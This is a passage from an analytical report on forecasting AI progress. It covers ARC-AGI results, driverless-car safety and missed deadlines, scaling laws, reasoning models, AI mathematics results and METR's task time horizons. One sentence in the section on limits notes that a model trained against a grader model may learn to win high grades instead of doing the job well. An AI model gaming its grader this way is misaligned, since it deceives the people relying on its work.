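Better models also made a large difference. On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results on non-public games. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the standard setup, for $26,000, and 99.9% when it could keep its reasoning, for $19,000. It took fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. More reasoning also saved money, because better plans needed fewer moves. Under the standard setup, medium reasoning cost $48,000 and scored 38.6%. Faisal gives later scores from December.

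| Model | Keeps only its notes | Keeps its reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not given |

ARC Prize uses the standard setup to compare companies on equal terms. The right-hand column is probably fairer for comparing models with people, since human players remember why they made their last move.

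### A remaining gap, or gaps that close faster

The three versions lasted for very different times before a system scored at least 75%.

| Version | Released | First score of 75% or more | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | November 2019 | December 2024, o3 | 5 years 1 month |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | December 2025, Poetiq with GPT-5.2 (public puzzles) | 9 months |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | July 2026, Zeng and colleagues' software with Anthropic's models (public games) | 4 months |

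The last two scores are for public puzzles and games. On games that are not public, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% in September, just over five months after the release of ARC-AGI-3.

ARC Prize describes the series as a way to measure the "residual gap" between current AI and artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. On this reading, each new version has shown that high scores on the previous one did not mean the gap had closed, because people could do the new tasks right away and the best models could not.

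The intervals in the last column of the table are a weak basis for forecasting a trend, because there are only three and the versions are not equivalent. ARC Prize designed each new version around the weaknesses of the models of its day, which were much stronger in 2026 than in 2019. Far more people were also working on the puzzles, with the competition growing from 1,430 teams in 2024 to 8,466 in 2026. The intervals also depend on cost, since programs that met the competition's spending limit took 20 months to beat ARC-AGI-2, not nine.

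The two readings are compatible, because researchers may keep finding tasks that people can do and machines cannot, even as machines master each new set faster. A forecaster who expects human-level AI soon also needs evidence that such tasks are becoming hard to find. ARC Prize does not think it has run out of them. Faisal reports that the organization plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to test whether AI can create new ideas instead of applying known ones.

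*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that Chollet's approach may test aptitude for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence. One result from the 2026 competition supports this. A model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 36% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard, well above the previous year's winning score on the hidden puzzles. Nobody would expect a model that small to have much general ability. However, ARC Prize thinks the skills behind the ARC-AGI-3 scores also contributed to the year's AI-assisted mathematical proofs, including the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. If so, those skills are useful well beyond puzzles, though high scores and proofs arriving in the same year are only weak evidence of a common cause.

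### Do models find the intended rule?

Someone can solve the miniature puzzle above without noticing that the left side mirrors the right, by copying each incomplete row from the matching row in the other half of the grid. That shortcut fails if the gap runs the full height of the grid. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that the solver has the concept of symmetry.

*The ConceptARC Benchmark* (Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell, 2023) presents ten puzzles for each of 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "above and below". Most are easier than Chollet's ARC puzzles. Anyone who understands a concept should solve nearly all the variations on it. People averaged 91%, while GPT-4 scored 33% even after the researchers improved its instructions.

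By 2025 the best reasoning models matched people on these puzzles when they received the grids as text. For *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* (Beger and colleagues, 2025), Mitchell's group had the models state the rule they had used and compared it with the intended one. With text, the models often reached the right answer using a rule based on superficial features, such as the numbers that stood for the colours, and they did this much more often than people. When the models received the grids as pictures, they got far fewer answers right, but many of their stated rules were still correct and they failed to apply them. Scores alone therefore overstated the models' ability to abstract from text and understated their ability to abstract from pictures.

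These findings support Mitchell's worry about shortcuts, but not the claim that machines lack concepts altogether, because the models stated the intended rule in many cases. The method is limited because a model, like a person, may state a rule other than the one that produced its answer.

ARC-AGI-3 leaves less room for shortcuts, since a player with a wrong idea of the rules wastes moves and loses points. ARC Prize observed that GPT-6 Astra wrote down the mechanics of each unfamiliar game as logical rules and invented its own shorthand for planning. A model that does this and then needs fewer moves than most people has probably grasped how the game works, but it may or may not be able to use the same idea elsewhere. For the original ARC puzzles, *PotARCin* (2026) examines whether a model that has inferred a rule can reuse it in closely related tasks.

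## Driverless cars

Solving 98% of a set of puzzles is a very good result, but a car that handled only 98% of the junctions it reached would be useless. In driving, the last few errors determine whether anyone can use the system. Companies also set dates for driverless cars, which makes their forecasts easy to check, and spent billions of dollars trying to meet them.

### From the desert races to the missed deadlines

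In March 2004 the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) offered $1 million for a driverless vehicle that could complete a 150-mile route through the Mojave Desert. The best entry covered 7.3 miles. Nineteen months later, five vehicles finished a 132-mile desert course, and the winner, from Stanford University, took just under seven hours. Six teams finished the 2007 race, which DARPA held on the streets of a closed air force base, where the vehicles had to obey traffic rules among other moving cars.

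Google hired several of the racers and in 2009 started its own project, which later became the company Waymo. Over the next decade, Google and the car makers announced dates for driverless cars.

| Forecast | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Google co-founder Sergey Brin, 2012: ordinary people will ride in driverless cars within five years | 2017 | Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in 2020 |
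| Tesla's Elon Musk, 2016: a Tesla will drive itself from Los Angeles to New York | 2017 | Tesla missed the deadline |
| Waymo, 2018: a ride-hailing service in Phoenix | 2018 | The service began that December, with staff behind the wheel |
| General Motors, 2017: robotaxis in large cities | 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise began charging for driverless rides in 2022 and lost its permits in 2023; General Motors stopped funding the service in 2024 |
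| Musk, 2019: more than a million Teslas able to work as robotaxis | 2020 | Tesla started a small service in 2025, with an employee in each car |
| Ford, 2016: a car with no steering wheel, in commercial service | 2021 | Ford never launched it, and its partner Argo AI closed in 2022 |

Waymo came closest. Automotive Fleet reported in 2018 that Waymo hoped to launch an autonomous service by the end of the year, and the company did so only by keeping a person in the driver's seat. Many competitors gave up. The California State Assembly counts 36 companies with permits to test cars in the state with a driver, down from a peak of 58.

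### The arithmetic of the long tail

The companies had cars that drove well in demonstrations. Most driving is repetitive, so a car that can handle the common situations can handle nearly every mile. The rest is a long tail of hugely varied situations, such as a mattress falling off a truck or a police officer waving traffic through a red light. Each is very rare, but together they happen often enough to matter. Solving one removes only a tiny share of the remaining failures, and the engineers may never have seen the next one.

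Even steady exponential improvement takes a long time to get through such a tail. Suppose that a car makes a dangerous mistake once every 1,000 miles. According to Waymo's safety data, human drivers in its cities have 0.21 crashes per million miles that seriously injure or kill someone, or one every 4.8 million miles. To make mistakes as rare as that, the developers have to cut them 4,800-fold, which takes 12.2 halvings. If each halving takes a year, progress looks like this:

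| Year | Miles per mistake | Chance of a faultless 20-mile ride | Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year sees a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 98% | every month |
| 3 | 8,000 | 99.75% | every 8 months |
| 6 | 64,000 | 99.97% | every 5 years |
| 9 | 512,000 | 99.996% | every 43 years |
| 12 | 4.1 million | 99.9995% | every 341 years |

A journalist who takes a 20-mile demonstration ride in year 0 will probably see nothing wrong. By year 6 an owner could reasonably think the car was finished, although the developers are only halfway through the work. The completion date also depends heavily on the halving time. The work takes six years if the halving time is six months, and 24 years if it is two years.

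A halving time of one year is a realistic assumption. Waymo's annual reports to the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) show that its test drivers had to take over about once every 1,240 miles in 2015 and once every 29,900 miles in 2020, so the takeover rate halved about every 13 months. At this pace, takeovers would become as rare as serious human crashes in about 2028. Waymo's cars were safer than human drivers well before that, partly because most takeovers would not have ended in a crash. If only one takeover in ten prevented a serious injury, the developers need about three fewer halvings. The estimate therefore depends a good deal on what counts as a failure. Companies also had some freedom in deciding which takeovers to report.

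Extrapolating from the DARPA results gives a very different date. The best distance rose from 7.3 miles to at least 132 in 19 months, doubling every four and a half months. At that rate, cars would have reached 4.8 million miles between failures by mid-2011. But the desert had no pedestrians or oncoming traffic, so the trend was for a much easier task.

Proving that a car is safe enough is slow too. To be 95% confident that its cars match human drivers on serious crashes, a company would need them to drive about 14 million miles without one. The companies testing in California together drove about 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025.

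### Moravec's paradox and common sense about people

In 1997, Deep Blue beat the world chess champion. In 2004, the best driverless vehicle got stuck after seven miles of desert, even though most teenagers learn to drive within a few months. Researchers call this pattern Moravec's paradox, after Hans Moravec, who observed that it is easier to make computers play checkers well than to give them the skills of a one-year-old.

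Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has made the brain extremely good at both, whereas abstract reasoning is recent and people do it rather badly. A teenager who takes a few months of driving lessons has also spent sixteen years watching how objects and people move.

Moravec expected rapid progress, even though his paradox sounds like a bottleneck argument. He thought that perception just needed far more computing power than chess and that computers would eventually have it. The paradox helps predict which tasks machines will master late, but not when they will master them.

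Sceptics made the stronger claim that driving requires common sense about people. Brooks, for example, pointed out in 2017 that drivers and pedestrians on narrow streets use glances and gestures to settle who goes first. On this view, a car that only tracks moving shapes will never cope with a busy city, however accurately it tracks them.

The results on city streets count against this. By June 2026, Waymo's cars had been in seven crashes that injured a pedestrian, while Waymo estimates that human drivers would have had 93. For crashes that injured a cyclist, the figures are nine and 65. Either the cars have learned enough about how people behave, or avoiding people takes less understanding than the sceptics thought. As with the Winograd schemas, machines can do a task without the common sense that people need for it. But the sceptics may still be right about rarer encounters in which a driver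 has to work out what somebody wants.

### What made failures rarer

Several engineering changes contributed. From about 2012, neural networks made cars much better at recognising what their cameras saw. Waymo's cars combine cameras, radar and laser scanners, which fail under different conditions, and use detailed maps. Its researchers reported in 2025 that their models' predictions of other road users' movements become smoothly more accurate as training computation grows. Nobody has published figures that separate the effects of these changes, and Waymo's crash statistics combine all versions of its software.

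Two other changes made the task easier. Waymo's cars drive only in areas that the company has chosen and prepared, so they avoid some of the rare situations. A person can also help the cars remotely. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, uses state data to count 161,824 stops for remote assistance in California from July to September 2026, or about one every 200 miles, the same rate as in the previous quarter.

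Waymo's cars need help hundreds of thousands of times for every serious crash. They can need help this often, usually without a serious crash, because a car that detects a situation it can't handle can usually slow down, stop and wait for advice. Developers don't have to solve every rare situation if the car can detect it. This made it possible to offer a service much sooner, but the approach works less well at freeway speed, where stopping is dangerous.

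### The safety record

By June 2026 Waymo had driven 271 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, or about 180 instead of 1,020. Its cars had three crashes with serious injuries, compared with the 58 it would expect from human drivers.

Waymo produced these figures itself, but an independent study broadly supports them. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. After the researchers removed duplicate reports and minor scrapes that a person would not have reported to the police, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. In San Francisco, the reduction for all crashes was only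 35%. The researchers could not calculate a rate for any other company, because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage.

Since the service began to grow, its safety advantage has increased only slowly. *Waymo Spotlights Safety Record* gives 73% fewer crashes with injuries over the first 22 million miles, so the injury crash rate relative to human drivers has fallen by about a third since then. This estimate is rough because the cities and the method of comparison have changed. Better software may also be unable to prevent some crashes. Nearly half of the remaining injury crashes are front-to-rear collisions, and in some of these the other driver presumably failed to stop.

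### What kind of growth

Waymo announces its ridership irregularly. The figures for May 2024 and March 2026 come from Oh, writing for Sherwood News. Those in between come from *Alphabet’s robo-taxi service hits a major new milestone after doubling ridership* (Mathews, 2024), Waymo (2024), *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year* (InsideEVs) and *Waymo Robotaxi Surges to 450,000 Weekly Paid Rides* (McKanna, 2025).

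```
Rides a week (each # is 25,000)

May 2024   ##                       50,000
Aug 2024   ####                    100,000
Dec 2024   ######                  150,000
Apr 2025   ##########              250,000
Aug 2025                           no figure
Dec 2025   ##################      450,000
Mar 2026   ####################    500,000
```

Waymo's weekly ridership has grown in something closer to a straight line than an exponential, although its annual totals look exponential. Waymo gave about a million rides in all the years before 2024, 4 million in 2024 and, according to Waymo (2025), more than 14 million in 2025. Weekly ridership rose by between about 12,000 and 25,000 rides each month. It doubled in three months in the summer of 2024, then took about six months to double again, then more than nine. In California, where Hubbard has data up to September 2026, rides grew by 50% in a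 year, a doubling time of about 20 months.

In late 2025 Waymo expected to reach a million rides a week by the end of 2026. In November 2026 *Fortune* reported more than half a million a week. The slowdown could be the upper part of an S-curve, but the data do not show where the ceiling is. Ridership also depends on the number of cars and cities, so it measures how widely Waymo uses its technology and is a poor measure of how quickly the technology is improving.

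### Back to the long tail on freeways

Waymo's comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways because its cars have driven too few miles on them. Freeways became the company's most visible problem in 2026. In May, its cars drove into construction zones, and it suspended freeway rides. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, reports that Waymo's June recall notice described more than a dozen such incidents. Freeway rides resumed at the end of July.

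On 5 November three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, south of San Francisco. The next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, and an officer had to swerve in front of it. The DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways on 11 November. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, a DMV spokesman says the new incidents followed corrective measures taken after the incidents in May. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides in the other states. It called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" and said nobody was hurt on Route 101.

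Road works are common, but crews mark them in many ways, and a correction based on past closures may not cover the next one. The patrol cars are a better example of what the sceptics had in mind. Human drivers who see police cars weaving slowly across every lane understand that the officers want everyone to stay behind them, even if they have never seen this before. However, these incidents are too few to establish a failure rate, and Waymo has not published one for freeways.

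### Technology, regulation and cost

Regulation delayed Waymo by months. California's DMV approved a much larger area of the state for its robotaxis on 21 November 2025, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. Waymo also needed approval from the state's utilities commission. It applied in January 2026, and the commission's decision took effect on 14 August (CPUC, 2026). Waymo had hoped to carry its first passengers in San Diego by the middle of the year.

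Regulation cannot explain most of the longer delay. Arizona had few restrictions on driverless cars, and Waymo still missed its original target there by almost two years. Regulators imposed the freeway ban and took away Cruise's permits, but both decisions came after failures on the road. A forecaster who treated these decisions as purely political would underestimate the technical problem.

Cost matters more now that the cars work well in cities. Ford and General Motors stopped funding their driverless services before these could earn much. Waymo kept going, but in the third quarter of 2026 its cars in California drove 48% of their miles without a passenger, up from 41% in the previous quarter. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, or that Waymo was preparing to enter new areas. The empty miles use staff time as well as electricity, because remote assistance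 rises with the distance driven.

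## Language models and the predicted limits to scaling

Language models improve smoothly as they get larger, much as Waymo's researchers found with their prediction models. Since 2020, developers have used scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that predict a model's error from its size, training data and computing power. These laws are trend forecasters' best evidence for a link between input and performance, and sceptics have repeatedly predicted that the link would fail.

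### Why steady gains need exponential growth

A language model begins with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in an enormous body of text. Its error is low if it gave a high probability to the token that actually came next. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models of different sizes and fitted the formula

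error = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is error that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, so ten times the parameters and ten times the data need a hundred times the computing. The table starts from Chinchilla, the model that DeepMind built using these results. The table's last column converts the error into the number of equally likely tokens the model is, in effect, choosing between.

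| Training computing | Parameters | Tokens | Error | Error above 1.69 | Equally likely tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.94 | 0.25 | 6.9 |
| 100 times as much | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.81 | 0.12 | 6.1 |
| 10,000 times as much | 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 1.75 | 0.06 | 5.8 |

Each hundredfold increase in computing halves the error that can still be removed. If computing grows fivefold a year, each halving takes just under three years. If developers instead added the amount of computing used to train Chinchilla each year, the first halving would take 99 years and the second another 9,900. Researchers at Epoch AI later found mistakes in the published constants, but the corrected constants give a curve of the same shape that falls slightly faster.

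Such formulas can be very accurate. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final error from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing. But a fall from 1.94 to 1.81 does not show which abilities the larger model will have. Larger models had been doing worse on a test of whether a bet was sensible given what the gambler knew at the time, but GPT-4 reversed that trend. Lourie and colleagues' finding that only 39% of tasks improved predictably also suggests that specific abilities are hard to forecast.

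### Many benchmarks on one scale

To find out whether abilities follow computing too, researchers need a measure that outlasts individual tests. A benchmark is uninformative while every model fails it and again once every model passes. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which joins many benchmarks together:

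score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α measures how sharply scores rise as capability increases. This is the logistic curve again, with capability in place of time. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If α is 1, a model scores 73% when its capability is one unit above the difficulty, and 88% when it is two units above. Researchers can compare two models that never took the same benchmark, as long as other models' scores link the benchmarks. The researchers chose the values of C, D and α that best fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

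Epoch AI scales the index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. The method uses no information about dates or computing power, so any relation to either is an empirical finding. Ho and colleagues found that within three families of Meta's Llama models, capability rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training computing, by about 9 points for each tenfold increase. Fivefold annual growth in training computing would therefore add about 6 points a year, and Ho and colleagues estimate that better algorithms added about 7 more.

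The split between computing and better algorithms is very uncertain, because it rests on 12 models and the results differ between model families. GPT-5 scored about 24 points more than the original GPT-4, and by this rough estimate, that gain would have taken about 500 times the computing without better algorithms.

### Predictions of a wall

Gary Marcus published "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" in the magazine *Nautilus* in March 2022. He pointed out that scaling laws are observations that may stop holding, and that they measure how well a model predicts words, not how well it understands them. He wrote that larger models were already faltering on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense, so the field might be close to diminishing returns. He proposed combining neural networks with systems that manipulate symbols by explicit rules.

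The diminishing returns Marcus predicted did not come. GPT-3.5, which OpenAI released the same month, scores about 119 on Epoch AI's index, and the best model of November 2026 scores 174. Marcus was right to separate word prediction from understanding, and models still state falsehoods with confidence. He can also point out that current systems write and run programs and use proof checkers, which brings them closer to the hybrid he recommended. But most of their ability still comes from the neural network, which is a much larger and better-trained version of the kind he thought was nearing its limits.

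In October 2022 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI made a more precise prediction, that developers would probably use up the supply of high-quality text before 2026. This would matter because, under the scaling formula, the error cannot fall below 1.85 with the data fixed at Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens, however large the model. In 2024 the same group raised its estimate of the supply to about 300 trillion tokens of public text and moved the date to between 2026 and 2032.

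Nobody outside the leading companies knows whether these companies have reached the limit, because most no longer publish the size of their training sets. Alibaba reported using 36 trillion tokens for its Qwen3 models in 2025, about an eighth of the revised estimate of the supply. Developers have also extended their training data by repeating good text and using models to generate more. The prediction may still prove correct about human text, but the limited supply of text has not stopped progress so far.

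In November 2024, The Information, Reuters and Bloomberg reported that the newest models from several laboratories were improving less than their developers had hoped. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and a leading proponent of its scaling strategy, told Reuters that the gains from larger pretraining had levelled off. At a conference that December, he said that "pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end", because computing power keeps growing but the supply of internet data for training does not.

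One of the disappointing models became GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025 as its largest yet. Its index score of 138 was about two points above the line that Epoch AI fits to models without reasoning training. This is weak evidence that pretraining was keeping its old pace, since GPT-4.5 is one of the ten models used to fit the line. The disappointment is easier to understand when GPT-4.5 is compared with o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI had released ten weeks earlier and that scored 143. Pretraining had not obviously stalled, but another way to use computing power was now giving better results. Pretraining has continued since then, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes that model, from September 2026, to work on both pretraining and reinforcement learning.

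Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and then Meta's chief AI scientist, rejected the whole approach. From 2022 he argued that human-level AI needs a model of how the physical world behaves, which text cannot supply. A four-year-old, by his estimate, has taken in at least as much data through the eyes as the largest language models have from text. He also argued that errors accumulate. If each token has a probability e of leading the answer astray, an answer of n tokens stays right with probability

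(1 − e)^n

If a model makes one error per thousand tokens, a 1,000-token answer is right 37% of the time, and a 10,000-token answer is almost never right. LeCun concluded that no amount of training would fix this, and in 2024 he advised students who wanted to build human-level AI not to work on language models.

The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that a model never notices and repairs a mistake. Current models do both, often with a program that checks their work, while still producing one token at a time. LeCun's argument about the physical world has held up better. Language models remain weaker at seeing than at reasoning about text, and success at mathematics or programming cannot show that they understand how objects move. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to found a company that builds the kind of model he recommends.

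### Learning from answers that a program can check

Reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method that AlphaGo used, changed the trend. A developer gives a pretrained model a problem whose answer a program can check, such as a calculation or a piece of code. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer many times, and training then makes the reasoning in the successful attempts more likely. The model learns nothing from a problem it always fails, which is one reason the method depends on good pretraining.

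Models trained this way write longer reasoning, try other approaches and revisit their mistakes. Developers can then get better answers by letting a model think for longer, as they did with o3 on the ARC puzzles. On a qualifying exam for the US mathematical olympiad, GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems in 2024, and o1 solved 74%.

An experiment by the Chinese company DeepSeek comes closest to isolating the cause. In January 2025 DeepSeek reported that reinforcement learning, with no worked examples of reasoning, raised an existing pretrained model's score on the same exam from 16% to 71%. A similar effect appears on Epoch AI's index, where DeepSeek-V3 scores 133 and R1, which DeepSeek built from the same pretrained model, scores 140. The two came out less than a month apart, and the seven-point difference is about what models without reasoning training had been gaining in a year.

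That older pace was 6 points a year, less than half the 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived in September 2024. The new line started about five points above the old one. If the old line had continued, the best model in November 2026 would have scored about 146. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*.

There is good evidence that progress sped up, but when and by how much are less clear. Ho and colleagues found that the pace nearly doubled from April 2024, five months before o1 was released. However, when they tested their method on simulated data with no acceleration, it wrongly detected one 38% of the time. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used a stronger test, fitting eight kinds of curve to the earlier part of each record and checking how well they predicted the rest. On three of four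 measures, separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models were among the best predictors, and the line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep as the other.

The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, showed no acceleration. Models had only five attempts at each task and no outside tools, and developers had not trained them for this setting. The three measures that accelerated focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where programs can check answers. Epoch AI therefore warns that the acceleration may be less general than it appears from the headline figures.

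Claude Fable 5.2 may be a sign of another acceleration. The reasoning line predicted a score of about 168 for that week, with a 90% interval of 164 to 174, and the model scored at the very top of that range. A single model cannot establish a new trend, especially when scores are revised. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Epoch AI first rated GPT-6 Astra at 166. By November, Epoch AI had raised the score to 169.

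### Mathematics

Results in research mathematics count against the critics' claim that language models only imitate reasoning. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) is the hardest part of a collection of original problems by expert mathematicians. A typical problem in the collection takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and solved the last problem that no earlier model had solved, as henry (2026) reported for the Chinese outlet QbitAI in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*.

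The two scores come from different versions of the test, because Epoch AI corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and removed 7 in June 2026. But even if those 19 had been impossible to get right, a score of 5% on the old version would correspond to only 8% on the other 31 problems, so the revision explains very little of the rise.

Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, recalls that models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 and won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. Models have also solved problems that no person had solved. In September 2026 OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which an AI had produced in 88 hours. The problem concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million each.

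On 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The conjecture, made in 1859, strictly limits how irregularly the prime numbers are spread, and many mathematicians considered it the most important open problem in mathematics. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several checking programs.

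The proof illustrates the role of error correction, which LeCun's formula leaves out. If each line had a one-in-a-million chance of containing an uncorrected error, the chance of 17 million correct lines would be about 1 in 24 million. But a proof checker rejects faulty steps, so a model can retry each step until it is right.

Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees "very little evidence that they [language models] can ask powerful questions" or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium problem without that ability. Both are right. The results refute the claim that language models cannot reason their way to anything new, but they come from mathematics, the subject best suited to reinforcement learning, because a program can check a proof but not whether a question is worth asking. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes a successor to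 Tier 4 made of 68 problems that were still open in August 2026. Its problems also require models to prove or disprove statements that people have already written down.

### When one driver replaces another

Many trend forecasters conclude from these years that when critics correctly notice one source of progress fading and predict a slowdown, another source takes over. This is Kurzweil's succession of technologies on a smaller scale. Critics can find the limits of an existing source, but its replacement may not have been invented yet, so an analysis that counts only known sources will tend to be too pessimistic.

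The lesson fits the pretraining slowdown well and the shortage of text fairly well. It fits Marcus's and LeCun's predictions less well, because they mainly argued that this kind of training would never produce certain abilities. They may have been right that pretraining alone would not be enough, since reasoning training was a new method. But reasoning training uses the same kind of network and needs the pretraining that they considered a dead end.

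There can also be gaps between one driver of progress and the next. Go programs barely improved for about six years before anyone found a better search method, and processors' clock speeds never resumed their growth after about 2005. Reasoning models arrived at about the time people began to worry about pretraining. That was partly luck, though a slowdown gives companies a reason to fund alternatives.

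Reinforcement learning also had unusual room to grow, because companies had spent little on it before. OpenAI reported using ten times as much training computing for o3 as it had for o1 about four months earlier. If reinforcement learning started with 1% of a company's training budget and grew at that rate, while the whole budget grew fivefold a year, it would take up the entire budget in less than a year. After that, it could grow only as fast as the budget. The index has nevertheless kept rising at about 14 points a year through 2026, so either the method still has room to grow or developers have become better at using it.

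### The limits that matter now

The supply of chips, which grows 2.5-fold a year, is the easiest limit to measure. If the growth of training runs slowed to that rate, the next halving of the removable error would take five years instead of three. Total progress on the index would slow less, by about a fifth, if algorithms kept improving at the same pace. This follows from Ho and colleagues' estimates, by which computing would add about 4 points a year instead of 6. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, algorithms would also improve more slowly.

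Electricity supply expands more slowly than chip supply because power plants and grid connections take years to build. Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute estimated in 2025 that the largest single training run could draw 4 to 16 gigawatts by 2030, compared with the output of about one gigawatt from a large nuclear reactor.

Money could run short sooner if customers do not pay for better models. Training costs have recently grown 3.5-fold a year, and at that rate a $1 billion training run becomes a $43 billion one in three years. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than for any earlier transformative technology. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, also finds that prices adjusted for quality are falling, by about half each year, but that the price of a completed task has stopped falling. Reasoning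 models use enough extra tokens to offset the lower price per token. A customer who always wants the latest ability therefore does not pay less for a finished job, even though last year's ability keeps getting cheaper.

The scarcest input may be training data for work that no program can check. Developers can generate mathematics problems and check the answers by machine, but they can't do the same for a legal strategy or a good research question. Companies can pay experts to grade answers, which is slow, or use another model, but then the model being trained may learn to get high grades instead of doing the job well. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks that Epoch AI's own staff do. None of them, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch AI's index, met the standard it expects of an employee.

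## The length of tasks AI can complete

A score of 174 on Epoch AI's index ranks a model precisely, but few people could say what work it represents. METR's time horizon uses a more familiar unit, the hours a skilled person needs for the tasks a model can complete. Much of the dispute about the pace of AI now concerns METR's chart of this measure. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that *The New York Times* has compared the chart to Moore's law.

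### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They assembled 170 tasks that a program can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Identifying which of four files is a shell script takes a person about three seconds. Writing a program that converts data from one format to another, after working out the rules from examples, takes about an hour. Making a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster takes an engineer eight hours.

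METR paid professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks and timed them. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people finish in one, two and four hours and a fourth gives up, the task counts as two hours long. METR had to estimate the length of 21 tasks. Each task has to be a single piece of work that nobody could easily divide, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't count as a thousand-hour task.

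Each model then tries every task about eight times. The researchers mark each attempt as a success or a failure and fit a logistic curve to the results, with the logarithm of human time along the horizontal axis:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, and β measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model's chance of success is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon.

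Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of two hours and an 80% horizon one-fifth as long, or 24 minutes. That makes β about 0.86, and the curve gives these chances:

| Time the task takes a person | Model's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 97% |
| 24 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 23% |
| 40 hours | 7% |

The same curve puts the 99% horizon at 35 seconds. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks and a few faulty ones could spoil the result. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also warns against reading the horizon as the time a model can work on its own, because models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

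### What a 50% chance means in practice

A simple explanation for the falling curve is that a model has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in each minute's worth of work. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) explores this idea, which is LeCun's formula for accumulating errors with minutes in place of tokens. A model with a two-hour horizon would then succeed on 50% of two-hour tasks, 25% of four-hour tasks and 12.5% of six-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon.

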